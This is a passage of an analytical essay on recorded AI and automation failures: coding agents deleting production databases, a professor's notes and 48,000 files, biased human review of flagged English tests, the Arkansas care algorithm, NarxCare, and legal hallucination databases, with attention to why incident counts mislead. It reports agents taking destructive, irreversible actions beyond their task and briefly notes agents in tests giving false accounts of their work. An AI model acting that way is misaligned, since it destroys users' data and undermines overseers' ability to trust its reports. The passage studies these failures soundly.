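Antipov (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test copy and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. The article's title, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, quotes the agent's message: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The agent disclosed its own error, whereas some agents in the Singapore and South Korean tests gave false accounts of their work.

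The third case ended better. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes an apology in which the agent conceded that he was right to be angry, so Baude had evidently noticed the deletion by then. He recovered everything from the version history in Dropbox, the online storage service. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) explains that this worked only because Claude could not access that history.

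| | PocketOS | July database | Professor's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine programming | Work on a developer's software | Renumbering pages |
| Access | A key the agent found in the code | Unrestricted rights | The professor's files |
| Loss | Live database and backups | Live database | Syllabus and a year of notes |
| How it came to light | The agent apologised after the deletion | The agent reported it | The professor apparently noticed |
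| Backups | Deleted too | Restored part of the data | Restored everything |

The outcomes depended more on where the backups were than on how bad the original mistake was. Even a request as harmless as renumbering pages led to the loss of a year's work, which Dropbox later restored. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for limited access and reversible actions.

Clear instructions do not always prevent harm. In September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project, but it misjudged where the copy ended and deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. Cross attributes this to a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, so a command aimed at what looks like a copy can reach the original.

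These accounts deserve some caution. Most come from the users who lost the data, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* says only that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files. News reports also get basic facts wrong. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which only supplied the model. It is also not always clear how careful the users were, since they may have granted broad permissions out of haste or habit, or as a gamble they knew was unwise.

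Larger losses seem possible in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season of television and months of editing. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases of agents doing damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has an interest in finding many cases, but the collection at least shows that such accidents are not confined to a few careless developers.

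### Reviewers who followed the software

A deleted database is hard to overlook, but wrong judgements about people can continue for years, even when the rules require a human to confirm each judgement.

People who want to live in the United Kingdom may have to prove that they speak English, and one way was a test run by the company ETS. ETS used voice-recognition software to find recordings in which the same person had taken the test for several candidates. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a flagged result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings. Hoffmann reports that the reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

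A reviewer learns almost nothing from a flag that appears on 97 per cent of recordings. Suppose 30 per cent of candidates had cheated and the software flagged every one of them. A flagged candidate would then have a 31 per cent chance of having cheated (0.30 ÷ 0.97), compared with 30 per cent for all candidates. The reviewers therefore had to rely almost entirely on their own listening, while the software marked nearly every recording as suspicious.

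Hoffmann thinks that automation bias and anchoring probably influenced the reviewers. That is likely, but they did not simply repeat the software's verdict, since they invalidated only just over half of the flagged tests. It is unclear whether they were trained to compare voices, so the case is stronger evidence about human review as organisations practise it than about expert review. Requiring two people to agree did not prevent the harm, so the EU's stricter two-person rule on biometric matches may also fail to prevent such harm.

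A weekly total would have revealed the problem, though no single recording would have. Hoffmann notes that nobody seems to have made that kind of assessment. She does not say who exposed the error or when, but it came to light too late to stop the government from acting on the results.

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Many people lost hours although their health had not changed. They noticed the cuts at once and complained, but they couldn't see the calculation. Neither the agency nor the supplier found anything wrong until recipients sued and forced them to inspect the software. The software had mishandled conditions including diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had miscalculated care for more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme.

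Professionals may also follow a score they doubt. NarxCare, a system used by American doctors and pharmacists, estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions. But in some states the police can see the data without a warrant, and doctors fear losing their licences if they seem to prescribe too much. Hoffmann reports that many therefore rely heavily on the scores, and that some patients in real pain go without medicine. A better understanding of automation bias would not help a doctor who follows the score mainly for fear of an investigation.

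### Errors that are easy to prove

Invented cases are well suited to a database because they are easy to look up and a judge can describe one in a sentence. Misrepresented cases take more work to prove. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds a third kind of error that is even harder to spot, an argument that harms the client and that the opposing lawyer has no reason to point out.

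Social Science Space reports that invented citations were the most common type of error in incidents up to December 2025, though misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common. This ranking may reflect how easily each error can be proved more than how often AI makes it. Suppose that in one year 1,000 filings contain an invented case and 5,000 misstate a real one. If courts notice and write about 60 per cent of the inventions but only 5 per cent of the misstatements, a database will contain 600 inventions and 250 misstatements, making inventions look more common when they were actually a fifth as frequent.

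Records in other fields also favor harms that are easy to notice. A program that miscalculates interest without visibly failing may not make news the way a lost database does. A patient who receives the wrong medicine may recover anyway, or get worse for reasons that seem natural. In the Penda clinics, blinded reviewers who looked for treatment errors found them in far more visits than staff had reported, though many of the errors were probably minor.

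Coverage also varies by country. Charlotin's is particularly strong for the United States because court information is easier to obtain there. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached only 100 British cases by late October 2026, even though it included suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Given the uneven coverage, the small British count is weak evidence that British lawyers are more careful.

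Incident records also omit errors that users catch themselves and errors that nobody catches. A court never learns of an invented case if the lawyer deletes it before filing or if nobody notices that it is false. The records include only errors that got past the user and that somebody caught later, in a setting where people publish their findings. They can show how such errors escape a check, but not what share of all errors the check stops.

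### Counts without a number of uses

"I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert. Whether he is right depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, which nobody knows. If American lawyers filed 100,000 such documents in the period that produced the 361 cases from 2026, courts found a problem in one in 277, but if they filed ten million, the rate was about one in 27,700.

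Neither figure would be the true error rate, because some false citations go unnoticed. At the rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1 in their test, 10,000 unchecked briefs with 20 citations each would include about 7,400 with at least one case that does not exist or has the wrong name. That is about 20 times the number of cases involving American lawyers that the database recorded in 2026. The gap could arise because lawyers remove nearly all of these errors, because they seldom rely on a model in this way, or because courts miss a great many, and the database is consistent with all three explanations.

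Trends have the same problem. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Recorded cases fell by 19 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2026. If use rose by a fifth over the same period, cases per use would have fallen by about a third, but only if courts remained equally good at spotting errors and equally willing to write about them. A judge who has seen many fake citations may deal with the next one in a sentence too brief for Charlotin to include.

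This also prevents a fair comparison with attacks. Cyera's 188 accidents can be fairly compared with a list of successful prompt injections only if both lists cover the same organisations and both kinds of event are equally likely to become public. A company may be more willing to admit an embarrassing accident than a breach, or may call an accident a breach because a breach sounds less like its own fault.

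Hoffmann recommends compulsory incident reporting that includes details of the AI system involved. Incident records would then depend less on journalists, and companies would be less likely to keep expensive internal accidents secret. To turn reports into rates, organisations would also have to state how many tasks of each kind they gave to AI and how they looked for errors. Otherwise, a hospital that audits every hundredth prescription would look more dangerous than one that waits for complaints, because it would report more errors.
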